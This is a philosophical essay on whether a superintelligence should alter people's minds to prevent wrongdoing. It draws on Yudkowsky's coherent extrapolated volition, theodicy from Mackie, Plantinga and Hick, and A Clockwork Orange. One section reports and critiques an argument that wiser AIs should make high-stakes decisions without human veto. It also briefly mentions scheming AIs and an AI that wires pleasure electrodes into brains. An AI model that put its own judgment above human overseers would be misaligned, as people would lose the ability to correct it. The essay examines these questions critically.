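Powerful help can also do harm by being too dependable. Yudkowsky mentions children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, some of whom never become capable of much because they never need to. A superintelligence could fix this by altering people to keep trying even when they know help will come. Yudkowsky prefers to look for changes to environments first, because altering people raises harder questions and he would want to go slowly. But he doesn't rule it out. In *Serious Stories* he asks whether to remove a pointless kind of pain from human brains, and answers, "Maybe we should."

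Yudkowsky proposes a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to learn and use for their own purposes. He takes gravity as his model. Everyone knows that gravity acts on all aeroplanes in the same way, so engineers study it and build accordingly, and nobody prays for it to spare an aeroplane. If a god adjusted events to suit each person, people would pray to that god instead. Yudkowsky also compares the rules to legal precedent. He once thought that judges followed old rulings out of respect for the past, and was impressed to learn that the purpose was to let people predict the law and plan around it.

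Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already described such rules. They would seem to be part of how nature behaves rather than legal regulations, and there would be few enough for anyone to learn in a reasonable time. One existing rule he would repeal is that people age, weaken and die.

One reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that the rules could stay simple, arguing that the improvements people want are so complicated that applying them would take intelligence. In that case, the reader said, people would be living under an alien mind pretending to be physics. The reply was that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produced them. This addresses where the rules come from, but applying a rule against unwanted suffering would still require something that could recognise suffering and tell whether it was wanted. Another reader complained that a legal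 system which prizes consistency repeats its mistakes for ever. A third wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme", and asked whether the AI would let him harm other people.

### Would better rules protect the victims?

Yudkowsky's essay does not answer that last question. If a law of nature kept blades and bullets from piercing human skin, a man who attacked his brother would fail, know that he had failed, and hate him as much as before. The brother would be safe, though nobody had read or altered the attacker's mind. Everyone would know the rule, so a man who decided against violence would not need to wonder whether a machine had decided for him.

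This rule would also end surgery. If it let blades cut people who consented, something would have to judge consent, including whether to presume it when someone arrives at hospital unconscious. Such exceptions would make the rule more humane, but also less like gravity, which works without anyone's judgment.

The manager who is about to defraud her pension fund is harder to stop. Suppose that no more than 1 per cent of a pension fund can leave it in any month unless trustees elected by the pensioners approve. She can't empty the fund on Thursday, but she can take slightly less than 1 per cent every month, or spend a year winning over the trustees. If the superintelligence changes the rule whenever someone finds a way round it, people can no longer rely on the rule. Some wrongs require only speech. A father can tell his daughter every day that she is worthless, and no simple rule could stop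 him without also stopping a great deal of other speech.

Still, better rules would weaken the case for the God Machine more than these gaps suggest, because the machine ignores lies and everyday cruelty, which rules are bad at preventing. It acts against murder and torture, which usually require physical means that rules could take away. Rape is the exception, because only consent distinguishes it from an act that the rules must allow. A defender of direct intervention would have to base the argument from victims mainly on rape and on the killings that the rules fail to prevent.

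### Asking what people would want

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky argues that programmers have no right to choose the world's rules for everyone, and that a superintelligence should at first act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would follow his instructions but would not give him what he wants.

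Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, and had become more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The superintelligence looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The superintelligence can exclude the murder from Fred's wishes without changing Fred.

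The superintelligence would do this for everyone, letting the modelled people influence one another as they matured, and would act where their wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes conflicted too much, the superintelligence would leave the matter open. He hoped it would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, recommends the scheme only to people who are extremely confident they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

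Yudkowsky says humanity's extrapolated volition could approve of rewiring people. He imagines that 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to take away the other 20 per cent's influence, or to make sure those people grew up selfish too. A kinder majority could presumably vote to make the selfish ones kind. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because he thinks if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

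Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky prints, says that it doesn't sound right for the system to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replies that a system based on everyone's combined wishes can later choose to leave each person alone, but a system that began by leaving each person alone could never change course. He adds that affecting people without their consent is a normal part of human life. An infant doesn't ask to become an adult, and he thinks it would be a mistake for a superintelligence to treat the infant's present wishes as final. The manager, however, is already an adult and has her own wishes about what sort of person to be.

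### Is hypothetical consent a kind of consent?

Suppose the superintelligence extrapolates the manager's wishes by modelling a version of her who has met the pensioners, thought for a year, and overcome the greed she dislikes in herself. This version would ask to be stopped and to be made to care about the pensioners, but the real manager says no.

Yudkowsky says that when humans decide such a case, Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. A machine might have neither fault, but that would only make it better at predicting what the manager would say, and wouldn't show that its prediction can replace her answer.

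Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would want because she can't tell them, but the manager can say what she wants. In Enoch's terms, the modelled manager's answer is evidence that the change would fit her deepest commitments, but the real manager hasn't had the final say. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, even the modelled manager would have only a small influence on the decision, since the superintelligence acts on humanity's combined wishes.

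The modelled manager's answer also depends on how the superintelligence changes the model. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as estimating what would happen if someone reached into your mind, added knowledge, gave you a year to think, and watched what you believed after fifty more years of growing up. So the superintelligence changes a model of the manager, then asks the model whether to change the manager. If it adds only facts, and the model could still have said no, the answer is some evidence of what the manager would want with more knowledge. If it gives the model more sympathy for the pensioners, the answer will naturally favour giving the manager more sympathy too.

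### The Super Happy People

The same difficulty arises when someone approves of a change after it has happened. In Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human expedition meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their own young and consider it moral. The Super Happy People, who are far more advanced than humans, want to end suffering wherever they find it, and offer to end human suffering by altering human minds. They are neither cruel nor lying. In one ending they make the change, and in the other the human crew destroys a populated star system to stop them from reaching the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky says he wrote the story partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

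Suppose the alien Super Happy People alter everyone, and the alteration itself makes people delighted with it. People would be delighted whether the change was good or bad, so their delight isn't evidence either way. An observer who thought beforehand that the change had a 30 per cent chance of being good should still think so after hearing eight billion people praise it.

People's approval of an argument can be evidence that it is good if they could have withheld that approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good argument for giving up some kind of pain persuades 80 per cent of the people who hear it, and a bad one persuades 40 per cent. If an observer is 30 per cent confident that an argument is good, and one person hears it and agrees, the observer's confidence should rise to about 46 per cent. It should rise further with each additional person who agrees independently.

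None of this shows that the change was bad. A woman who recovers from depression on medication may be glad of it, and the medication has helped make her glad. Few people would dismiss her opinion, because other evidence supports it. She wanted to get better before she took the medication, her friends recognise her, and she can complain about the side effects or stop taking the tablets and compare. The man with the brain stimulator judged his behaviour differently once his doctors turned it off. After the Super Happy People have finished, nobody is left who could make such a comparison.

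The refusal of unaltered humans isn't conclusive either, because they have never lived without suffering and may defend it because they are used to it. But at least the Super Happy People didn't cause that refusal. Some readers of the story also doubted that anyone could remove suffering and leave the rest of a person intact. The first alteration might drive people mad, and the aliens would then need a second to stabilize them. The aliens would have no example of a sane human who cannot suffer, so they would probably make people more like themselves. Young raises the same problem with the God Machine on a smaller scale.

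This result does not require good intentions. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The people with the electrodes would be the least likely to complain, but Agar thinks that researchers will probably learn to prevent such disasters.

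### Which changes of value are legitimate?

If neither the person before the change nor the person after it can judge it neutrally, we can judge the process instead. Ammann (2023) begins a series on this problem with *Premise one*, which argues that people's values are malleable. She then compares two people who come to love jazz. A man who finds it boring suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for weeks and goes to concerts until he enjoys it. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but only the man's change seems acceptable.

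Ammann says this is because he directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She offers this as a starting point and acknowledges grey areas. By her standard, a manager who changes after meeting the pensioners changes legitimately, even if a superintelligence arranged the meeting, as long as it did so openly and she was free to leave. The change would not be legitimate if she simply woke up with new sympathies. Prior consent would help, but it might not be enough if she could not stop the process once it had begun.

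A reader objected that some good changes can't stop halfway, just as someone on a dangerous hanging bridge may be safer walking on than stopping. Ammann agreed that her standard would sometimes forbid changes that people had good reason to want. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button secured each person's participation in the change. She accepts this loss because she thinks giving up legitimacy risks something much worse, but people would die in wars that the button would have prevented.

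A superintelligence could also go wrong by preventing people's values from changing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor hinder legitimate ones.

### A machine built in 1850

Suppose American engineers had built a God Machine in 1850 and given it the morality of the country's voters. That year Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act, which punished people for hiding anyone who had escaped from slavery. A Quaker in Ohio is about to let a fugitive family sleep in her barn. The machine gives her a sudden respect for the law, and she sends for the marshal, believing she has thought better of a reckless plan.

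The family is returned to slavery, and the country also loses the people who might have changed public opinion. Abolitionists were a minority in 1850, and they persuaded others partly by breaking laws that most voters accepted. The machine would have made each of them content with those laws. If it had also altered the enslaved people, a survey today might find that nobody objected to slavery, and people living under this value lock-in would mistake it for moral agreement.

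C. S. Lewis described the general danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is often the power of some people over others. Each generation shapes the next, but its children resist and make their own changes. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be subject to its power. Lewis called the people who would hold this power the Conditioners. He thought that once they stepped outside humanity's shared moral tradition, they could only follow their own impulses in choosing which values to install.

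In his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man*, Joe Carlsmith mostly disagrees with Lewis about what would guide them. He argues that someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth can still tell persuasion from brainwashing and refuse to brainwash anybody. He also argues that people aren't unfree just because their values have causes, since everyone's values do. But he thinks Lewis raises a serious question about how to avoid tyranny over future people. The 1850 machine would be such a tyranny whether or not moral truth is objective, because it would have stopped later Americans from revising what the voters of 1850 believed.

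Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid this mistake. It would be guided by what the voters of 1850 would have thought if they had known more and lived with the consequences, and they might well have rejected slavery. Yudkowsky wants it to anticipate when people would realise with horror that one of their ordinary practices is a crime. But he also imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and even some abolitionists might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about a good future would appal us too.

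This makes the result very hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the superintelligence planned and say only yes or no. If the judge is horrified, he may have found a catastrophe, or he may be like the visitor from 1800.

### Would a superintelligence know better?

The obvious reply to the 1850 example is that the builders gave the machine their own morality, and a superintelligence could work out a better one. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes a detailed case for relying on such a machine. It starts from the same history of moral error. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people in almost every past society did terrible things with a clear conscience, so we probably do too. Examples may include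 our indifference to the suffering of wild animals and the possible mistreatment of conscious digital minds, which might one day vastly outnumber us.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that good advice would be enough, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. On this view, if AIs became wiser and more virtuous than people, they should make most high-stakes decisions themselves. Allowing humans to overrule them would be like letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

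Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, reach part of this conclusion starting from a concern for safety. They argue that a powerful machine that copied human behaviour would be dangerous, because people treat one another and other animals badly. The machine would need better ethics than ours, and it might then discourage things we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group. They point out that losing the freedom to keep slaves or send children to work in factories was progress. But they also worry that such machines might restrict people so skilfully that nobody noticed, and ask whether we want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

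Neither proposal requires altering human minds, so someone could accept both and still object to the God Machine. In Price and Vold's example, an AI allocates hospital treatment. Senior doctors lose some discretion but keep their opinions, and can say that the AI is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving AIs political rights, and perhaps leaving the solar system under human control while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

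The difference matters most for finding out whether the AIs know better. There is no agreed way to score moral judgement as there is to score chess, so Bentham's Bulldog wants several conditions met before any handover: strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, a good record on less important decisions, and a willingness to revise their values. Professional philosophers could also judge whether the AIs reason about ethics better than the best humans do. Each of these tests requires people who are still able to reject the AIs. If the AIs had already altered the philosophers, the philosophers' praise would be no better evidence than the delight of people whom the Super Happy People had changed.

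Bentham's Bulldog also recommends making an early handover reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention that would let humans take back control. People who had handed over only their decisions could regret it and call the convention. If the AIs had also altered people's minds, those people might never want to call it, even though they would still have the right to.

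## Why God does not make everyone good

For centuries, people who believe in an all-powerful and perfectly good God have had to ask why he doesn't make everyone good. This question is part of the problem of evil, which is whether such a God could exist alongside so much cruelty and suffering. If believers have a good answer, it might also be a reason for a superintelligence not to alter human minds.

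### Mackie's argument

Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that it is contradictory to believe in both evil and an omnipotent, wholly good God. A wholly good being eliminates evil as far as it can, and an omnipotent being can do anything logically possible, so if God were both, there would be no evil. Many theists reply that evil comes from human free will, and that a world of free people who sometimes do wrong is better than a world of automata who never do. Mackie answered that God could have improved on both worlds by making only people who always freely choose well. If a person can freely choose well once, it is logically possible for that person to do so every time.

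Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, sets out the argument in steps, slightly shortened here:

1. God is omnipotent, omniscient and wholly good.
2. An omnipotent being can bring about anything that is logically possible.
3. It is logically possible that all free people always do what is right.
4. So God can create free people who always do what is right.
5. If God can create such people and is wholly good, then any free people he creates always do what is right.
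6. So no free people whom God creates ever do wrong.

Since people plainly do wrong, Mackie concludes that no such God made them free.

Someone might object to step 3 by saying that freedom requires some wrong choices. Mackie replied that this turns freedom into randomness. If the manager's choice doesn't come from her character, it is hard to see why she would deserve credit for it, let alone why God would put up with cruelty for the sake of such choices.

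Mackie also asked why God does not leave people free to choose well and step in when he sees them "beginning to will wrongly". The God Machine does almost exactly this in the story Savulescu and Persson published 57 years later. Mackie thought that if God could step in but doesn't, theists must say that a freely chosen wrong is not really evil, because its freedom outweighs its wrongness. That doesn't seem to follow, because a father can let his adult son marry for money, think the choice is bad, and still think it would be wrong to prevent it. But the father's reasoning is much less convincing if his son is about to torture someone.

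### Plantinga's free-will defence

Plantinga begins by correcting step 2. God can create, at most, whatever it is consistent to say that he creates. For example, there could logically have been people whom God did not create, but God cannot create such people. Step 4 then has two readings. It could mean that God creates free people and makes them always do right, which Plantinga considers contradictory, because people whom God makes do right aren't doing it freely. Or it could mean that God creates free people who in fact always do right. That is consistent, but whether they always do right is up to them.

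Plantinga illustrates this with a man called Smith, but the argument also applies to the manager. Suppose God wants to create a manager who freely refuses to sign the transfer, but she would sign if he created her and left her free. If God prevents her from signing, she isn't free to sign, and if he doesn't, she signs. Either way, he doesn't get a manager who freely refuses, because he cannot make that decision for her.

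Perhaps everyone God could create would freely do at least one wrong thing. God could then avoid moral evil only by creating no free people. Plantinga doesn't claim that this is true or even likely. Mackie had accused theists of contradicting themselves, and a consistent story is enough to answer that charge. Plantinga also says, again without claiming that this is likely, that earthquakes and other natural evils could be the work of Satan and his followers. The philosopher Raymond Bradley objects that God is unable to avoid evil in Plantinga's story only because of plans he made in advance.

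The defence also assumes that an action isn't free if earlier causes determine it. Antony Flew, another critic of theism, denied this, and thought that God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone freely did right. Plantinga replies by introducing a new word. He calls an action "unfettered" if it is free in Flew's sense and also undetermined, and says that a world of good and bad unfettered actions is better than one where every action is good but determined. This settles the dispute about the word "free", but a compatibilist can still ask why having undetermined actions is worth so much cruelty.

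This is a problem for Harris, who agrees with Milton's God about the freedom to fall but thinks that some version of compatibilism is probably right. If it is, God could apparently have made people who were free to fall but never fell.

### Hick's answer

Plantinga shows at most that God and evil could both exist, whereas John Hick tries to explain what the evil is for. In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) says that sceptics complain the world is uncomfortable because they think of it as a home for finished creatures, like a cage a man builds for a pet. Hick prefers the view of Irenaeus, an early Christian bishop, who taught that God made people immature and that they must grow into his likeness through their own free choices. On this view, the world is a place of "soul-making", a phrase from Keats.

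EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* identifies two assumptions behind this account. The first is that even God cannot produce mature people by decree, because they have to cooperate in becoming mature. The second is that people who have faced and mastered temptations are good in a richer way than people God created good. According to *Freedom, Evil and Farrer*, Hick concedes in later writings that God could have placed people in a "morally frictionless environment", where nothing would stop them from acting well. His case then rests mainly on the claim that goodness is worth more when people have struggled to achieve it. In *God and the problem of evil*, Earp points out that Hick himself admits this is a value judgement.

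Many people would share that judgement. Suppose two of the manager's colleagues have never stolen anything. The first has never wanted to, while the second has gambling debts and has turned down several chances to pay them off with the firm's money. It is natural to admire the second colleague more. But few parents would wish gambling debts on their children to make the children's honesty more admirable, and the pensioners might prefer the first colleague as a trustee. Overcoming a difficulty can be admirable even when there is no reason to create the difficulty.

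Hick replies to Mackie that people whom God had built to choose well would be like a patient carrying out a hypnotist's suggestions. The patient feels free and nobody around him is forcing him, but he isn't free in relation to the hypnotist. The comparison fits the God Machine at least as well, because the manager who puts down her pen believes she has changed her own mind.

Hick then argues that soul-making needs a dangerous world. He imagines a world in which nobody can suffer. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank's safe refills itself, and a child who falls from a height floats to the ground. Nobody needs courage or generosity, because there is no danger and nobody is in need. People lose the idea of a wrong action, because no action harms anyone. Scientists have nothing to study, because gravity works only when it is safe. Such a world might be very pleasant, but he calls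 it "the worst of all possible worlds" for forming character.

Part of this argument wouldn't apply to a law of nature that always kept blades from piercing skin. Scientists could study that law, and people would still have plenty to fear. Hick compares our world with one that contains no suffering, but that comparison doesn't show that a world with somewhat less suffering would be worse for forming character. He says that if our world lacked its particular dangers, it would need others, so he doesn't seem to think any one of them is indispensable.

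The philosopher Michael Hemmingsen objects that Hick has to condemn social progress. If people can earn virtue only where there is suffering and evil, they should presumably regret a vaccine that ends an epidemic, because nurses lose a chance to be brave. Hick could answer that researchers earn virtue by developing the vaccine. But that opportunity also ends once they succeed, as they are trying to do.

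### Ivan Karamazov's objection

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha about a five-year-old girl whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse all night, where she cries and prays to God. People have told Ivan that nobody could learn to tell right from wrong without such cruelty. "Why should he know that diabolical good and evil when it costs so much?" he asks, in a passage that Persson and Savulescu quote against Harris. Ivan is willing to suppose that everyone will one day live in harmony and understand why it all happened, but he refuses a place in that harmony if it requires suffering like the girl's. When he asks Alyosha, a religious novice, whether he would torture one child to death to make everyone else happy for ever, Alyosha says he would not.

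The girl's parents might repent and become better people, but she would have suffered for their lesson. Other children die of such treatment before they can learn anything. Survivors may become worse people, and Hick admits that suffering sometimes leads to resentment, fear, selfishness and "disintegration of character" instead of courage.

Hick replies that soul-making continues after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) says that if any life were finally wasted, God would be either less than perfectly loving or less than all-powerful. He therefore believes that everyone will eventually share an endless good and see that it justified whatever they went through to reach it. He distinguishes this from compensation, in which those who had suffered most would receive the most. On his view, the girl does not suffer only for her parents' benefit, since she too will enjoy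 this unlimited good.

An infinite good would outweigh her suffering, but it would also outweigh twice as much suffering, and it would be just as infinite if she had not suffered at all. To justify what her parents did, Hick needs to show that somebody could not have reached this good without it. That is hard on his own account, because a child who dies peacefully at five must also complete her growth in the next life. If that child can do so without being tortured there, it isn't clear why other children need to be tortured here. If she can't, the next life must contain horrors too.

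Ivan would also question the victims' eventual approval, because the girl will judge her life after God has resurrected or re-created her personality, and God may have put some of that approval there. Hick would say that her response remains free. He also wonders whether memories of suffering might spoil heaven, and suggests that forgiveness may transform them, or that the journey may be so long that people forget their earthly lives entirely. If they do forget, someone might keep her hard-won courage without knowing how she won it, and to her it would be no different from courage that God had supplied ready-made.

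Some suffering seems to teach nobody anything. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), Hick argues that even our inability to explain such suffering serves soul-making. If people could see that every misfortune was useful or deserved, they would have little reason to pity anyone. This may explain why some suffering should look pointless, but it makes Ivan's complaint worse, because the girl would be suffering partly so that strangers could feel compassion.

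### Learning from one's own wrongs

The best reason for letting the manager sign is that she might learn from what follows. She could come out of prison ashamed and stay honest for the rest of her life. But people don't always learn the right lesson from experience, and when she got away with a smaller theft ten years ago, she learned that nobody checks.

Harris objected that the God Machine would prevent anyone from learning from moral mistakes. But it would still let people commit lesser wrongs and learn from those, and Persson and Savulescu think some wrongs are so horrific that preventing them is better than letting people learn whatever they realistically can from committing them.

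A failed attempt can also teach someone a good deal. If the bank freezes the transfer, the pensioners lose nothing, but the manager still faces the investigators, the trial and her former colleagues, and she knows what she was ready to do. The God Machine would make her think she had decided against the fraud, and she would have much less to be ashamed of. She might learn more from a fraud that succeeded. A drunk driver who kills someone probably remembers it better than one the police stop in time, but nobody thinks the police should wait until he has killed someone so that he learns more.

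### What a superintelligence could borrow

Plantinga's defence would not excuse a superintelligence that let the manager sign. He explains why God might be unable to create free people who never do wrong, but the manager already exists, and the machine only has to stop one fraud. By Plantinga's reasoning, it could not make her *freely* refuse, but it could block her decision, and the pensioners would keep their savings. Even if everyone is bound to do at least one thing wrong, the machine could let her fiddle her expenses and still stop her from robbing the fund. Plantinga could also rely on a mere possibility because he was answering a charge of contradiction, whereas people deciding whether to switch on a machine need to know what would probably happen.

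Hick's argument loses more of its force when applied to a superintelligence. He concedes that without a life after death, soul-making could achieve only "a very partial and fragmentary success". A superintelligence that let a murder happen in the hope that the murderer would repent could not promise the victim a life after death. Davies, in *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*, finds Hick's account hard to accept and suggests that a defence like Plantinga's, together with an appeal to mystery, may be all that Christians can offer. A superintelligence could not fall back on mystery, because if it let people die for reasons nobody could understand, people would naturally suspect that its engineers had made a mistake.

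Hick's view that hard-won goodness is worth more also applies here. It gives a superintelligence some reason to leave people with real temptations and difficulties, but much less reason to leave them with torture. A defender of Hick might answer that once the machine had removed the worst evils, the next worst would seem intolerable, and it would keep going until people had nothing left to struggle against. That could happen if it judged evils only by comparison with one another. But a stolen bicycle does not hurt its owner more when nobody is being murdered, so a machine that measured the actual harm would have a reason to stop.

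The machine's fallibility is a reason against altering people, but also a reason against leaving them alone. It might alter an innocent person whom it mistook for a murderer, or leave a murderer alone because it wrongly predicted that he would reform.

Mackie also asked whether an omnipotent being can make something that it can't later control, a problem he called the paradox of omnipotence. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it does so, and if it can't, it never was omnipotent. Mackie responded by distinguishing the power to act from the power to decide what powers other things have. God could have used the second power once, to give people an independence that he could not take back. A superintelligence could do something similar by permanently destroying its own ability to alter minds. That would answer much of Sparrow's objection that such a machine dominates everyone, but the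 machine could then no longer prevent killings that can be stopped only by altering the killer's mind.

### Should believers object to the God Machine?

Persson and Savulescu ask why billions of people who are comfortable with an all-seeing God should be uncomfortable with their machine. They say that nobody accuses God of violating privacy, though he knows every thought. Some atheists do, including Christopher Hitchens, who compared God to a dictator able to convict people of thought crimes, but Persson and Savulescu are challenging believers. They add that God could also block decisions to torture children but never does, and they think it counts in the machine's favour that it would.

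A believer can answer that God is perfectly good, whereas a machine might malfunction. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who allows people to torture children may not be perfectly good, and that a God who never interferes would not stop a fanatic from destroying humanity. Their reply gives people a reason to doubt God, but no reason to trust the machine. Believers can also point out that the machine would rewrite their thoughts, whereas God only knows them. That answer is harder for Christians to give if they believe that God sometimes changes people's hearts, as he is said to have done for Paul, who had been persecuting Christians. Another difference is that people would have to decide to build the machine, while God's existence isn't up to anyone.

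*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* compares Harris's view to the free-will defence, since both treat the freedom to do evil as valuable enough to outweigh the evil that results. Against Harris, Douglas uses a standard reply to the theist, that someone who sees a murder about to happen should stop it, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom. In this case, at least, the freedom is worth less than the victim's life.

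A theist can say that God's position differs from that of a passer-by who stops one murder, because a God who stopped every murder would leave nobody free to commit one. The passer-by also grabs the murderer's arm and leaves his mind alone. The God Machine would stop every murder, and would do so by changing minds. But a superintelligence, like a passer-by, would not have created the people involved and could not offer the victim another life, and nobody expects a passer-by to allow a murder because the murderer might learn from it.

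## Forced treatment in A Clockwork Orange and in the courts

The God Machine would correct people without their ever noticing. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), a future British government corrects a young man through a slow, painful treatment that he fully remembers.

Alex, the narrator, is fifteen when the story opens. He and his friends beat, rob and rape strangers for fun, and he is sentenced to fourteen years in prison after killing a woman in her house. Two years later he hears about Ludovico's Technique, a treatment that gets prisoners out early and is supposed to keep them from coming back. The prison governor, who dislikes the scheme, warns Alex that it isn't a reward but says he will be free in about a fortnight, and Alex signs the consent form.

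The doctors inject Alex with a drug that he thinks is vitamins. They strap him into a chair, clip his eyelids open and show him films of beatings, rapes and massacres while the drug makes him desperately ill. He begs them to stop, but they carry on. By the end of the fortnight, he feels sick whenever he is tempted to hurt someone, even without the drug.

Alex is still tempted by violence after the treatment. At a demonstration for officials, a man insults and hurts him. Alex longs to hit back, but he starts to feel sick and licks the man's shoe to make the sickness go away. The prison chaplain objects that Alex acted from fear of pain and can no longer make a moral choice. Dr Brodsky, who runs the treatment, answers that he is concerned only with reducing crime, not with motives. The treatment is behaviour control, like making the pension-fund manager put down her pen while she still wants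 the money.

The treatment is also crude. Alex feels sick whether he is attacking someone or defending himself, so he can't fight back when his former victims beat him after his release. The doctors also set some of the films to classical music, which he loves, and now Beethoven makes him sick too. Nobody intended this, though Brodsky remarks that it may serve as the punishment. Later, opponents of the government lock Alex in a flat and play music through the wall until he jumps out of the window. He survives, and doctors undo the conditioning, leaving him as violent as before.

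In the last chapter of Burgess's novel, Alex is eighteen and has grown bored with violence. He meets an old friend who has married, and finds that he wants a wife and son too. Nobody has treated him or argued with him to bring about this change. The American publisher left this chapter out, and Stanley Kubrick's 1971 film ends without it, so many people know only a version in which Alex cheerfully returns to his violent life.

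The full novel gives some support to letting people grow up on their own, but a novelist can decide that his character will reform. Many real delinquents stop in their twenties, though not all, and Alex's reform doesn't bring back the woman he killed. Alex expects his son to do the same terrible things at the same age, and doesn't think he will be able to stop him.

### The Little Alex argument

The chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses evil may be better than one who has "the good imposed upon him". Edward Shorter and Susan Bélanger, writing on Oxford University Press's blog, take this to be the book's central message. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller thinks the chaplain is right, and admits in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017) that this commits him to the apparent paradox that the bad can sometimes be better than the good.

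John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2016), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. It is better, all things considered, for people to be free to do wrong, and even to do it, than for someone to force them to do right.
2. Moral enhancement that works on the brain takes away the freedom to do wrong.
3. So it is a morally inferior way of getting people to behave well.

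Hauskeller says that anyone who accepts step 1 must rank four possible worlds like this:

| Rank | Are people free to do wrong? | What do they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | They choose to do right |
| Second | Yes | They sometimes choose to do wrong |
| Third | No | They always do right |
| Worst | No | They do wrong |

The dispute is over whether the second world is better than the third. Hauskeller doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument that it is, and thinks people have to consult their moral intuitions and weigh one value against another.

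Burgess's story encourages the intuitions that forcing goodness on someone is wrong and that forced goodness is worth less. Neither intuition supports the ranking. A reader can believe that the doctors wronged Alex and that he deserves no credit for being nonviolent, and still think the town is better off now that he isn't attacking people.

Danaher borrows a further objection from the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Steve Maitzen. When a man has murdered ten people, nobody thinks it counts even slightly in his favour that he did it freely. Yet when someone does good, it does seem to matter that she did it freely. In his later paper, also called *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (Danaher, 2018), Danaher explains the difference by suggesting that freedom isn't good in itself but raises the value of other goods, as a catalyst speeds up a reaction.

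Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good deed is worth 10 if forced and 15 if done freely, while freedom adds nothing to a bad deed. A hundred forced good deeds are worth 1,000. If people are free and one of the hundred deeds is a petty theft worth −20, the total is 1,465. If it is a murder worth −2,000, the total is −515. So freedom gives the better total unless the wrongs are grave. Persson and Savulescu draw a similar line for the God Machine, which allows petty theft but prevents murder.

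Hauskeller could reject the numbers and insist that freedom is valuable in itself, even when someone uses it to kill. But he would then have to say that a free murder contains something good that an unfree one lacks, and most people would call the free murder worse.

Danaher's other reply is that moral enhancement need not remove freedom. On one traditional view, the will stands outside the chain of physical causes. Danaher points out that a drug acting on the brain could hardly affect such a will, though he allows that moral enhancement might threaten freedom on subtler versions of the view. If freedom instead means acting on one's own character and responding to reasons, then the nausea does make Alex less free, because he still has a violent character but can't act on it. A different treatment might change what he wants, or help him see why other people's pain is a reason to stop. He might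 then be as free as before, or freer. An imperfect treatment would also leave him able to do wrong sometimes.

Hauskeller answers by turning from free will to political freedom, and so to the question of who has control. He accepts that people may never have controlled how they think and feel. But when someone engineers them to be good, he argues, other people gain that control, and the engineered people find it harder to see themselves as the equals of those who decided what they would be like. He thinks this holds even for a volunteer, because her earlier self rules her later one, much as if she had signed a contract to become a slave.

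Danaher doesn't see why influence from other people should be worse than influence from genes or accidents of upbringing. Teachers have far more power than small children, and we accept this because education helps children become adults' equals. A treatment that made someone better at responding to moral reasons might do the same. Someone who volunteers for treatment limits what her later self can do, but so does anyone who chooses a school.

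The comparison with education seems right for some treatments, but a teacher's power over a pupil eventually ends. A machine that could adjust a person's desires at any age would keep its power over her, and she would never become its equal. A person who chooses a school can also regret the choice later, whereas a change to her desires could remove her ability to regret it.

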